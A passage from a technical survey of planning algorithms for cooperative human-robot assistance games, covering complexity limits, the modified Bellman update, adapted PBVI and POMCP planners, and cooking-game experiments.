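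Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63.2%) of the best coverage. The same limit therefore applies to assistance games, even when every reward is 0 or 1 and the human's action is purely a signal.

### An algorithm that reaches the limit

An efficient algorithm can achieve this fraction in every one-round game, including those where the human's action affects the reward directly. The algorithm needs to search only the assistant's policies, because once a policy is fixed, the human can find the best action for her θ by checking each one.

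Ananthakrishnan and colleagues represent such a policy as a set of pairs (aᴴ, aᴬ), each meaning "if the human does aᴴ, do aᴬ". The set may contain only one pair for each human action, a type of constraint known as a partition matroid. For a given θ, a set of pairs is worth the reward of its best pair, because that is the one the human will choose:

V_θ(S) = max_{(aᴴ, aᴬ) in S} r(aᴴ, aᴬ; θ)

This function is submodular, which means a new pair adds less value the more pairs the set already has. In the kitchen, tray A serves three dishes if the robot has no other tray, but adds only one if the robot already has tray C.

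The algorithm first relaxes the problem by giving each pair a weight between 0 and 1 instead of including it or leaving it out. If rewards are 0 or 1, the relaxed value for θ is the total weight of the pairs that satisfy θ, capped at 1. This function is concave, so standard methods can maximise it efficiently. Other rewards work the same way because V_θ is a sum of capped terms like this one.

The algorithm then has to turn the weights back into a policy. A simple method shows where the fraction comes from. For each button, the planner picks a tray at random, using the weights as probabilities. Suppose the pairs that satisfy some θ have a total weight of 1, spread over m buttons. The probability that no button gets a suitable tray is at most (1 − 1/m)^m, which is below 1/e. The policy therefore satisfies that θ with probability greater than 1 − 1/e. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more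 elaborate rounding method with the same guarantee.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

When the players repeat the game T times, no planner tells them both what to do, and θ may change from round to round. The benchmark for their total reward is 1 − 1/e times the total that the best fixed pair of policies would have received.

The human runs the planning algorithm on her own and plays her half of each joint policy it produces. These joint policies fall short of the benchmark by an amount that grows roughly as √T. The algorithm also changes its policy only about √T times, which matters because the assistant learns its half by trial and error and must start again after each change. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action, and all it needs to know about the game is its own actions and the rewards it gets.

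A learner of this kind loses about √(pT) if the best policy changes p times. With about √T changes, the loss is √(√T × T), or T^(3/4).

The players can do better if they agree on a code in advance. When the human changes her policy, she announces a message by playing a random sequence of actions that both players know, then encodes the assistant's new policy in further actions. With ten actions each and a million rounds, the announcement takes 12 rounds and the message takes 10. The probability that she ever plays the announcement by accident is at most one in a million. With this code, their total loss grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate.

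For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600 and √T is 1,000. These figures leave out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions, so the real losses could be much larger.

Extra rounds do not let an efficient algorithm beat 1 − 1/e, unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never outputs "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and has a reasonable chance of outputting "yes" when the correct answer is "yes". Most researchers believe RP is smaller than NP.

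The proof uses a stronger form of Feige's result, which says that it is NP-hard to distinguish coverage problems in which some choice of k sets covers everything from those in which no choice covers much more than 63.2%. Suppose an efficient learning algorithm could guarantee 73.2% of the best reward in the long run. One could run it on a coverage problem for a polynomial number of rounds and check the policies it produced. If full coverage were possible, the policies would average at least 70.7%, so with reasonable probability at least one would exceed 69.4%. In the other kind of problem, no policy could exceed 68.2%, the limit the proof uses. The algorithm would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in the way that RP requires.

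The guarantees also require the sequence of θs to be fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each θ after seeing how the players have behaved so far, the players may never do as well as the best pair of policies in hindsight. For example, with three values of θ and two human actions, that pair can ignore the rarest θ and succeed at least two-thirds of the time. But if the players choose their policies independently, the adversary can always find a θ that they will get right at most half the time. They therefore average at least one-sixth of a point per round less than the best pair, however long they play.

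Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the standard assistance game, a long interaction in which θ stays the same. Their hardness result applies to it, since two steps are enough to make the problem hard, but their 63% guarantee does not.

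## The modified Bellman update

Most of the coordinator's plans differ only in what they prescribe for the human. Malik and colleagues therefore search only the robot's plans and, for each one, calculate what a human who knows θ would do. This still produces an optimal joint policy.

### Calculating the human's choice

A human who thinks ahead chooses her actions according to how the robot will respond. The probability of each human action therefore depends on the robot's plan, so the planner cannot tabulate these probabilities before it starts.

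Value iteration supplies the missing information at the right moment. It works backwards from the last step, so by the time it evaluates a plan, it already has the α-vectors of everything that could follow. Suppose the robot's plan σ is to take action aᴿ now and then follow the plan v(aᴴ) if the human does aᴴ. A human with reward parameter θ can expect each of her actions to earn

Q_H(s, θ, aᴴ, σ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α_{v(aᴴ)}(s′, θ).

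The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the discounted value of the robot's next plan in the state that her action leads to. She picks the action with the highest value, so the α-vector of the whole plan is

α_σ(s, θ) = max_{aᴴ} Q_H(s, θ, aᴴ, σ).

This modified Bellman update takes the best human action separately for each s and θ, whereas the ordinary update averages over the human's actions using fixed probabilities. Malik and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, so they can write it outside the maximum. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the version above, which also works when actions have their own costs or rewards. If chance affects the next state, the robot's next plan can depend on s′ as well as aᴴ.

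The calculation works because an α-vector lists a plan's expected reward in each hidden state, and the human knows which state she is in. Her expected reward is therefore the entry for her θ. A player unsure of the state would have to average several entries, weighted by her belief.

The rest of value iteration stays the same. The planner builds the robot's plans step by step, computes each one's α-vector with the new update, and removes plans that are not best at any belief. Once the plans cover the whole game, it chooses the one with the highest average value under the prior P₀. To get the human's half of the joint policy, it also records which of her actions gave the highest value.

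### One backup in the cooking game

The two-step cooking game shows what the new update changes. Under plan σ₁, the robot adds bread first, then adds meat if the human's first ingredient was tomatoes and nothing otherwise. The next table gives the human's action values at the empty counter, assuming she makes her best move in the second step.

| Human's first action | Counter after the first step | Robot's second action | Q_H if she wants a sandwich | Q_H if she wants soup |
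|---|---|---|---|---|
| bread | two bread | nothing | 1 | 0 |
| meat | one bread, one meat | nothing | 1 | 0 |
| tomatoes | one bread, one tomato | meat | 0 | 1 |
| nothing | one bread | nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, for example, she can finish a sandwich by adding bread, but soup still needs two units of tomatoes and she can add only one. The highest value in each of the last two columns is 1, so the α-vector of σ₁ is (1, 1). A human who wants a sandwich should start with bread or meat, and a human who wants soup should start with tomatoes.

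Plan σ₂ differs only in the second row, where the robot adds tomatoes. The values in that row become 0 for a sandwich and 1 for soup, and the α-vector is again (1, 1). But meat is now a good first move if the human wants soup and a bad one if she wants a sandwich. She can work this out because she knows which plan the robot is following.

With a human who picked at random among the ingredients she still needed, the same two plans had α-vectors of (1, 1/6) and (1/2, 1/2). Some plans fail for soup even with the best human response. If the robot adds bread and then adds nothing in every later step, the plan's α-vector is (1, 0), because the two players can never put enough ingredients on the counter for soup.

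### Why the joint policy is optimal

The robot's inference from an action depends on what the human would have done for every other θ, so choosing her action separately for each θ may seem wrong. For instance, if she starts choosing meat when she wants soup, the robot can no longer infer from meat that she wants a sandwich.

Once the planner has fixed σ, however, the robot's beliefs no longer affect what she earns. The plan already specifies the robot's response to each action, so her choice when she wants soup has no effect on her reward when she wants a sandwich. For any belief b,

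max_δ Σ_θ b(θ) Q_H(s, θ, δ(θ), σ) = Σ_θ b(θ) max_{aᴴ} Q_H(s, θ, aᴴ, σ).

The planner searches over whole prescriptions δ on the left side, but finds the best action for each θ separately on the right. With three human actions and ten values of θ, it must compare 59,049 prescriptions on the left and calculate 30 action values on the right.

The update therefore gives each robot plan the value it has with the best possible human partner. Choosing the robot plan with the highest value then gives the best joint policy. Malik and colleagues make this argument in terms of pruning. They say that the inner maximum always keeps the human's best action, so the algorithm never discards an optimal choice.

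Pruning the robot's plans is safe too. If a later plan is not best at any belief, the players can replace it with one that is at least as good at the belief the robot will then have. The human may change her choice in response, but only if she gains by it.

Hadfield-Menell calls any pair of mutual best responses a pedagogic equilibrium. Some of these equilibria are worse than others, but the modified update finds one of the best because it searches all the robot's plans. The update requires a complete specification of the game. Learning to play assistance games optimally is a separate problem, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe as still open.

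### A human who does not see everything

Both equations rely on the human knowing the state. Suppose one step remains, she wants a sandwich, and the robot will add nothing. The counter holds one unit of bread and a covered pot that is equally likely to contain bread or meat. She should add meat if the pot contains bread, and bread if it contains meat. The update would use the better action in each case and give the plan a value of 1. But she cannot see into the pot, so she would succeed only half the time.

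*Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing* (Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet, 2020) covers the case where neither player sees the whole state, but one player sees everything the other sees and does. In an assistance game, that player is the human. She can act on her own belief about the state, while the robot keeps a probability distribution over the beliefs she might have. The paper's update again lets the planner choose the human's action separately for each of her possible beliefs. One update takes time polynomial in the number of those beliefs, joint actions and joint observations. If the players' combined observations reveal the state, the method becomes equivalent to that of Malik and colleagues.

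Xie and colleagues tested three versions of their planner on standard problems with ten steps. The fastest version solved the two-door tiger problem optimally in 2.3 seconds when it kept the last seven steps of the less-informed player's history. With some shorter histories, its lower bound on the best value exceeded its upper bound, so the results were unreliable. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* extends this kind of saving to teams of more than two players.

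### How many plans remain

The new update leaves far fewer plans to consider. With two recipes and three actions for each player, the coordinator has 27 actions, while the robot has only three. Before any pruning, the numbers of plans are:

| Steps | Robot's plans | Coordinator's plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27 |
| 2 | 81 | 531,441 |
| 3 | 1,594,323 | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ |

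A two-step plan contains four decisions, so the robot has 3⁴ plans and the coordinator has 27⁴. Malik and colleagues prove that the update reduces the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, which is 3² = 9 here. Without pruning, this factor applies to every decision in the plan, so after two steps the total factor is 9⁴ = 6,561.

The number of robot plans does not depend on the number of recipes. With ten recipes there are still 81 two-step plans, compared with 9.8 × 10²⁰ for the coordinator. Each additional recipe only adds entries to the α-vectors. Malik and colleagues also note that planners can save more work because the robot sees part of the state, such as the counter, and needs a belief only about θ.

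The number of plans still grows doubly exponentially with the length of the game, because a plan for t steps contains (3ᵗ − 1)/2 decisions. Pruning helps, but finite-horizon assistance games are PSPACE-complete, so no exact method is likely to be fast in every case. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider planning over the robot's beliefs still intractable for a robot that must work out its strategy while assisting someone.

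For a long game with few recipes and a fully rational human, it may be better to track which values of θ remain possible, because the work per step then does not depend on the game's length. The modified update is better for a short game with many recipes, because the number of possible sets of remaining θ values grows exponentially with the number of recipes, while the number of robot plans does not depend on it.

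### The exact solver in practice

Malik and colleagues compared value iteration using the standard and modified updates in the cooking game. They first used two ingredients, so each player had three actions, including doing nothing. They varied the number of recipes and measured how long each method took to find the optimal robot policy on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

| Recipes | Standard update (seconds) | Modified update (seconds) |
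|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 394.546 | 0.111 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.219 |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.307 |

The modified update was about 63 times as fast as the standard method with two recipes and about 3,500 times as fast with three. Adding the third recipe made the standard method 89 times slower. This is close to the expected slowdown, since a third recipe multiplies the number of unpruned two-step plans for the coordinator by 81.

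Adding an ingredient increased the running time of both methods more than adding a recipe did. With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. An extra ingredient adds one robot action and one human action that each plan must cover, so the number of unpruned two-step robot plans rises from 81 to 1,024.

These results show that the modified update greatly improves on ordinary value iteration for the coordinator's problem, but not that it beats every other exact method. With so few recipes, a planner that tracked which ones were still possible might also have solved these games quickly.

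Malik and colleagues used the same idea to speed up approximate planners based on selected beliefs or simulated games, which can handle larger problems.

### Humans who make mistakes

The planner can also use action values to predict a human who does not always choose the best action. Let π_H(aᴴ | Q_H) be the probability that she chooses aᴴ given the values of all her actions. The update becomes

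α_σ(s, θ) = Σ_{aᴴ} π_H(aᴴ | Q_H) Q_H(s, θ, aᴴ, σ).

A common choice for π_H is the Boltzmann-rational model:

π_H(aᴴ | Q_H) = exp(β Q_H(s, θ, aᴴ, σ)) / Σ_a exp(β Q_H(s, θ, a, σ)).

The parameter β measures how reliably she chooses good actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality. Its effect depends on the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward changes her choices in the same way as doubling β.

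In the cooking game, suppose β is 5 and the robot follows σ₁. If one of her four actions would complete the dish in the last step, she chooses it with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or about 0.980. That probability is also the value of opening with tomatoes if she wants soup. The other openings are worth 0, so she opens with tomatoes with probability e^4.90/(e^4.90 + 3), or about 0.978. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a value of 0.959 for soup.

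A similar calculation gives 0.973 for a sandwich, which is slightly higher because she has two good openings. The α-vector is therefore (0.973, 0.959) instead of (1, 1). With β = 1 it falls to (0.293, 0.166), because two steps give her two chances to make a mistake.

The human model can be any function of her action values, but it does not cover someone who follows a rule unrelated to those values, such as copying the robot's last ingredient. The planner must also be given π_H, including β, and the method assumes that the human can predict the robot's plan well enough to have these action values.

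With a noisy human, the robot's policy can be optimal only for the assumed model of her behaviour, rather than being half of the best joint policy as it is with a rational human. Malik and colleagues' proof of optimality relies on the human picking her best action, so it does not extend to every noisy human.

For example, suppose she has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and β is 5. She chooses the better one 99.3% of the time, so the players earn 0.993 on average. Now suppose the robot finds a more helpful response to the worse action, which raises its value to 0.5. Although the robot's response has improved, the average falls to 0.962 because she now chooses the worse action 7.6% of the time instead of 0.7%.

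The robot would therefore get more reward by committing in advance to be unhelpful after the human takes the worse action, although it would prefer to help once she had taken it. A planner that compares all plans will find this commitment. A planner that prunes may discard it, because the unhelpful response is worse in every state. The best advance commitment is therefore distinct from a policy in which the robot makes the best choice at each step, though the two have the same value when the human is rational.

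Some kinds of noise do not cause this problem. If she aims for the best action but takes a random one with a fixed probability, a better response to a bad action does not make that action more likely. Pruning is then safe for the same reason as with a rational human.

### The earlier belief-based method

A year before the modified update, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) solved small assistance games with a Boltzmann-rational human. The paper calls the human pedagogic because she considers what her actions will teach the robot, and the robot pragmatic because it takes this into account when interpreting her actions. In its version of the game, the human sees the robot's action before choosing her own.

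Fisac and colleagues calculate values directly for each belief b of the robot. Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is what the players can expect to earn if they take those actions and θ is the true parameter. The method combines four rules:

- The human chooses aᴴ with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).
- The robot uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule to calculate its new belief b′.
- The robot chooses the action with the highest expected value of Q under its current belief.
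- Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of Q at the next state and the new belief b′.

These rules are circular. The value of a human action depends on what the robot will believe after seeing it, which depends on how likely the human is to choose it for each θ. That likelihood depends on the action's value. The planner works backwards from the end, and at each step it must find a fixed point, where the values and beliefs are consistent with each other.

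Malik and colleagues avoid the circularity by fixing the robot's plan first. They can then calculate the human's action values from that plan, without needing the robot's belief.

There may be more than one fixed point. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The robot can take each button as a request for the object of the same colour or of the other colour. Both interpretations are consistent because the human will press whichever button gets her the right object. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people tend to settle on an obvious convention, such as matching colours. They leave the choice between fixed points to future work. In the plan-based method, the two conventions are different robot plans, and the planner can choose either.

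Beliefs are continuous, so Fisac and colleagues used a finite grid of them to solve a game with two recipes. This is practical when one number describes the belief, but the grid grows quickly with the number of recipes. If probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs for two recipes, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Malik and colleagues point out that this approach lacks the optimality guarantee of their exact method and handles only Boltzmann-rational humans.

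In the two-recipe game, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but soup also needs the tomatoes puréed, and only salad contains spinach. Either player can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. In the second turn, the human waits. A pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup, because she would have added spinach if she wanted salad. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew her goal sees the same actions but fails to work out what she wants.

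Fisac and colleagues also used a modified form of POMDP value iteration to solve a four-recipe game with a robot that initially considered each recipe equally likely. They compared the pragmatic-pedagogic pair with a pair in which the human acts as an expert, ignoring what the robot might infer, and the robot expects this. The table gives each pair's probability of cooking the right dish.

| Human's rationality | Human ignores the robot's inferences | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
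|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helped very little when the human was close to random, since the robot could not rely on her signals. At β = 2.5, a human who taught did about as well as a perfectly rational one who did not. All these humans were simulated, and each behaved as the robot's model predicted.

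## Point-based and sampling-based planners

Even with the modified update, the number of robot plans grows doubly exponentially with the length of the game. Most of these plans are best only at beliefs the robot will never hold, so approximate planners ignore them. Point-based planners search for good plans at a limited set of beliefs, while sampling-based planners simulate games from the robot's current belief. Malik and colleagues adapted one planner of each kind to assistance games and stated a guarantee for each. The adapted planners are much faster than the originals, but their guarantees are less secure than the one for exact value iteration.

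### Point-based value iteration

Point-based value iteration (PBVI), the method of Pineau and colleagues, keeps a finite set B of beliefs and at most one α-vector for each. To update a belief b, it considers each action a and, for every observation z, picks the old vector that would be best afterwards. The action is then worth

Σₓ b(x) R(x, a) + γ Σ_z max_{α in Γ} Σ_{x, x′} b(x) P(x′, z | x, a) α(x′),

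where Γ is the set of old vectors. PBVI keeps the new vector that belongs to the best action.

The maximum is inside the sum over z, so the planner chooses an old vector separately for each observation. This is valid in a POMDP because the robot's actions after one observation don't affect its reward after another. With 20 old vectors and four observations, an exact update builds 20⁴ = 160,000 new vectors for each action, while PBVI makes only 20 × 4 = 80 comparisons for each action at each belief.

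One example is the two-step cooking game with a human who picks at random among the ingredients she still needs. If B contains only the belief that the two recipes are equally likely, PBVI finds σ₁, the plan that adds nothing after the human adds meat, without listing all 1,024 two-step plans. But it then has only σ₁ to use at every other belief. If the robot were certain that she wanted soup, σ₁ would earn 1/6, while σ₂, which adds tomatoes after meat, would earn 1/2. PBVI would also find σ₂ if B included a belief that gives soup probability 4/5.

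PBVI therefore alternates between updating its vectors and adding beliefs. It simulates one step forward from its current beliefs to find others the robot could reach, and favors those far from the beliefs it already has. Pineau and colleagues roughly double the size of B each time. The planner can stop after any round and use the best plan found so far.

The error of PBVI depends on how well B covers the reachable beliefs. If δ_B is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest one in B, then

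error ≤ (R_max − R_min) δ_B / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The proof relies on nearby beliefs having similar values. If a vector is the best at b, it can't be much worse than the best at a belief close to b. The errors of successive updates then add up, but discounting limits the total.

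The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, a δ_B of 0.1 gives a bound of 40, although no policy can earn more than 20. To guarantee an error below 0.1, the planner would need about 4,000 evenly spaced beliefs even with only two recipes.

In a game with a rational human and two recipes, the robot can reach only three beliefs. If B contains all three for every state of the counter, δ_B is 0, and PBVI should be exact as long as each update finds the best vector at its belief. Finding that vector is much harder in an assistance game than in an ordinary POMDP.

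### Can the robot still choose separately for each human action?

Malik and colleagues replace the fixed observation probabilities in PBVI with the human's choice probabilities, which they calculate from her action values. Their planner expands the belief set B by simulating a human response to each robot action and keeping the new belief farthest from the existing ones. They state the same error bound as for ordinary PBVI.

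In an assistance game, however, the robot's response to one human action affects how often she takes the others. For a rational human, an exact update at state s and belief b has to find

max_{aᴿ, v} Σ_θ b(θ) max_{aᴴ} [ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α_{v(aᴴ)}(s′, θ) ],

where v assigns an old vector to each human action. The inner maximum compares all her actions, so the sum no longer splits into one part for each action. The planner has to choose v as a whole.

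A small game shows what can go wrong. The human wants either a sandwich or soup, with equal probability, and can ring a bell or stay silent. The robot then makes a sandwich, soup or salad. The reward is 1 for the dish she wants, 0 for the other and 0.7 for salad either way, minus 0.1 if she rang. In one optimal joint policy, she rings only when she wants soup, and the robot makes soup if she rings and a sandwich if she doesn't. The average reward is then (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95.

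In the PBVI update rule that Malik and colleagues print, the planner chooses a vector separately for each human action and calculates that action's probability from the candidate vector alone. This amounts to assuming that the robot would make the same dish whether or not the human rang the bell. She would then never ring, because ringing would lower the reward by 0.1 without changing the dish. The planner therefore assigns ringing zero probability, chooses salad after silence, and values the game at 0.7.

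The printed rule can also count the same reward twice. Suppose the human puts a cup on the left or right of a table, the robot then pours on one side, and they earn 1 if the sides match. She is certain to put the cup on the left if "pour left" follows and on the right if "pour right" follows, so each plan contributes 1 to the sum. The rule therefore gives the game a value of 2, although the highest possible reward is 1. The pseudocode in the same paper refers to a separate next plan for each human action, but it loops over the old vectors one at a time and doesn't specify how to combine them.

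Trying every combination would fix both mistakes, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of human actions. With 20 old vectors, the planner must check 160,000 combinations for each robot action if the human has four actions, and 25.6 billion if the human has eight. No algorithm can always find the best combination quickly unless P = NP, because this update contains the one-round assistance game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved hard. In that game's terms, the human's actions are the signals and the old vectors are the possible responses. Their approximation algorithm could find a combination with at least 63% of the best one's value when rewards are not negative, but the losses might compound from one update to the next.

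*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* lists Malik and colleagues' game among those that are tractable because their information is one-sided. In its method, the planner first fixes a continuation, meaning the joint policy for all later steps, and then chooses for one player at a time. In the bell game, fixing the continuation means deciding what the robot makes after the bell and after silence. The planner can then easily work out when she should ring, and the hard part is choosing among the continuations.

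The error bound therefore holds for a rational human if every update is exact, but PBVI is then no longer guaranteed to run in polynomial time. The proof in Malik and colleagues does not address this trade-off. It constructs a new POMDP whose hidden state includes a constant α-vector, which fixes the human's behaviour, and then applies the proof for ordinary PBVI. In the actual game, however, the robot chooses the vectors and the human responds to its choice.

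The original proof of the bound also fails for a Boltzmann-rational human, because it assumes that an exact update never magnifies the difference between two estimates of future value. Suppose one estimate gives her two actions values of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives 0.7 and 0, so that each value differs by 0.1. With β = 5, her expected value is 0.562 under the first estimate and 0.679 under the second, a difference of 0.117. Discounting by 0.95 reduces this to 0.112, which is still larger than the original difference. The error grows because her choice probabilities change along with the values, which cannot happen in the POMDP that the proof constructs.

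### Searching a tree of simulated games

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, by Silver and Veness, introduces partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which plans during play and needs only a simulator that returns a next state, an observation and a reward. POMCP builds a search tree in which each node is a history of actions and observations. The node for history h stores the number of visits N(h), the average reward V(h) that followed those visits, and a collection of hidden states from the simulations that passed through it.

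Each simulation has the same steps:

- Draw a hidden state from the robot's current belief.
- At each history already in the tree, choose the action with the highest V(ha) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha)).
- On leaving the tree, play the rest of the game with a simple policy, such as choosing at random.
- Add one new history to the tree and update the averages along the path.

The square root is an exploration bonus that is large for actions with few trials, and the constant c scales it. The search therefore spends most of its simulations on promising actions but continues to try the others.

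When the time runs out, the robot takes the action with the highest average return and receives a real observation. The node for that action and observation becomes the root of the next tree. The hidden states stored there approximate the new belief, so the planner never has to apply Bayes' rule to the whole state space. Silver and Veness used the method on a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partially observable PacMan with about 10⁵⁶.

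The value estimates provably converge to the optimal values if the belief is correct and the exploration constant c is suitable. The average error at a history h falls in proportion to log N(h)/N(h), where N(h) is the number of times the search has visited h. The proof treats each history as a state of an ordinary MDP, whose transition probabilities come from the POMDP and stay fixed throughout the search.

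The number of actions is the main problem for the coordinator of an assistance game. In a cooking game with six ingredients and two recipes, each player has seven actions, so the coordinator has 7² × 7 = 343. After one step there are 637 possible histories. Spreading 30,000 simulations evenly among them would give each about 47, too few to try all 343 next actions even once.

### A running average for each θ

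Malik and colleagues remove the prescriptions from the tree. Robot actions and human actions alternate, and each simulation draws a θ along with the rest of the hidden state. After history h and robot action aᴿ, the planner chooses an action for the simulated human using

V_θ(h aᴿ aᴴ) + c √(log N_θ(h aᴿ) / N_θ(h aᴿ aᴴ)).

V_θ is the average reward and N_θ is the number of visits in simulations with that θ. A rational human takes the action with the highest total, and a noisy human chooses according to the probabilities in her model. After each simulation, the planner updates the robot's averages and the human's averages for the θ it drew.

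In the game with six ingredients, there are now only 49 histories after one step. If the simulations were spread evenly, each history would get about 612, with seven robot actions to compare. An extra recipe adds seven more averages for each robot action instead of multiplying the number of prescriptions by seven.

The modified Bellman update works with a fixed robot plan, but in the adapted POMCP both players' choices change during the search. Malik and colleagues argue that with enough exploration, the planner tries every human action infinitely often, so the human's estimated values converge to the true ones. The game then becomes a POMDP, to which they apply Silver and Veness's convergence proof.

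Changing one player's policy changes the other's best response, so learning is a joint optimisation problem, as *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) points out for teams in general. Even if the search tries each player's actions infinitely often, it may not try the right combinations often enough.

In the bell game, suppose the simulated human starts by ringing equally often for both dishes. Whether or not the bell rings, sandwich and soup are each right half the time, so each earns less on average than salad, and the robot settles on salad. Ringing is then worth 0.6 and silence 0.7, so the human settles on silence.

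The search keeps exploring, but ringing looks equally bad whichever dish the human wants, so she tries it about equally often for both. The robot still learns nothing from the bell, and making salad remains its best response. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. To get from 0.7 to 0.95, the human would have to start ringing for only one dish, and the robot would have to learn to make that dish when the bell rings. Chance differences early in the search might lead there, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee it. The proof does not rule out the search settling on a pair of mutual best responses that is worse than the optimum.

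Ordinary POMCP avoids this trap if it searches over the coordinator's actions. "Ring for soup and stay silent for a sandwich" is then a single action with its own branch of the tree. On that branch the bell always means soup, so the robot learns to make soup when it rings. Silver and Veness's convergence proof applies because the coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP. The adapted planner lacks this guarantee but searches a much smaller tree. Running it several times from different random seeds and keeping the best pair would reduce but not eliminate the risk of a poor result.

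### The 2018 experiments

Malik and colleagues compared their adapted planners with the originals in the cooking game. For PBVI, they measured the value each version reached in one hour. With three or four ingredients, both reached the maximum of 0.9025. With five, ordinary PBVI still had a value of 0, while the adapted version reached the maximum with five, six and seven.

The sampling-based planners were compared by value after a fixed number of simulations. The comparison included a third method, factored-value POMCP (FV-POMCP), which Amato and Oliehoek (2014) designed in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* for teams whose members share all their observations. Such a team can plan as one agent, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of members.

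FV-POMCP divides a joint action into smaller, possibly overlapping parts. In a team of firefighters, for example, one part might describe what two neighbouring firefighters do. For each part, FV-POMCP records the average total reward of the simulations that included it, then looks for the joint action with the highest sum of these averages. A second version also divides the histories, so each part has its own smaller tree.

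The method works well when the value of a joint action is close to a sum of separate contributions. Amato and Oliehoek prove that even when the value is exactly such a sum plus random noise, the estimates converge to the true values plus a bias. The bias arises because every part is credited with the whole team's reward, and its size depends on which actions the search tends to combine.

Signalling is a poor fit for this kind of sum. Ringing for soup helps only if the human stays silent when she wants a sandwich, so a planner that scored the two halves of her prescription separately could miss the value of the combination.

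The results for games with four recipes were:

| Planner and budget | Original | FV-POMCP | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBVI, one hour | 0.451 | not applicable | 0.679 |
| POMCP, 30,000 simulations, four ingredients | 0.429 ± 0.183 | 0.511 ± 0.124 | 0.631 ± 0.221 |

The maximum of 0.9025 in the earlier games equals 0.95², the value players would get if they always succeeded and the reward were discounted for two steps at 0.95. On that scale, ordinary PBVI succeeded half the time with four recipes, and the adapted version about three-quarters of the time. The shortfall could come from too few beliefs, too little time or a poor combination of vectors. The values for the sampling-based planners vary so much that their ranges overlap, so this one comparison is weak evidence.

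The evidence is stronger in the experiments that vary the number of ingredients. With two recipes and 30,000 simulations, the adapted planner did best at every number of ingredients. Ordinary POMCP did poorly with more than four ingredients, and FV-POMCP did better but gave erratic results. Only the adapted version solved the games with six and seven ingredients. In the six-ingredient game, Malik and colleagues also ran all three planners for 500,000 simulations, and the adapted version approached the true value fastest.

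The second test problem for the sampling-based planners was a cooperative version of RockSample, in which a rover collects rocks on Mars. Only the human knows how valuable each type of rock is. The human and the rover take turns driving, starting with a few moves by the rover. The test used a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks.

A player's action here is a sequence of moves, so the number of actions grows quickly with the number of moves per turn. When the rover could make more than one move per turn, ordinary POMCP and FV-POMCP ran out of memory almost immediately on a machine with 16 GB. With two moves per turn for each player, the adapted planner solved the problem in under two hours. The convergence theorem alone does not establish that the resulting policy is optimal, although Malik and colleagues describe it that way.

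### Why 10¹⁰ states can still be a small game

One of the cooking games had about 10¹⁰ states, nearly all of them due to the possible quantities of ingredients on the counter. The robot can see those quantities, so it has to infer only the recipe, and the experiments used just a few recipes.

The players can also reach very few of those counters in a short game. With seven ingredients and two steps, the human and robot can add at most four units, so only 330 counters are reachable, including the empty one. POMCP never processes the others because it visits only the states that occur in its simulations.

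More reward parameters or a longer game would be a much harder test. For a rational human with ten recipes, each counter state can occur with up to 1,023 beliefs, and each extra step multiplies the number of histories by the number of action pairs. In RockSample, the rover's position and the record of sampled rocks have only 25 × 2⁴ = 400 combinations, and the difficulty came from the large number of possible routes.

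### Using what the robot can see

General planners can exploit the split between the visible state s and the hidden θ. Ong and colleagues (2010) studied mixed-observability MDPs, in which the agent sees part of the state and has to infer the rest. A planner for these problems can track a belief over the hidden part alone and keep a separate set of α-vectors for each visible state.

With 1,000 world states and ten reward parameters, an ordinary α-vector has 10,000 entries, while one for a known world state s has ten. This reduces the memory needed to store beliefs and the computation needed to compare plans. It does not reduce the number of prescriptions, but a planner could combine it with the modified update, which does.

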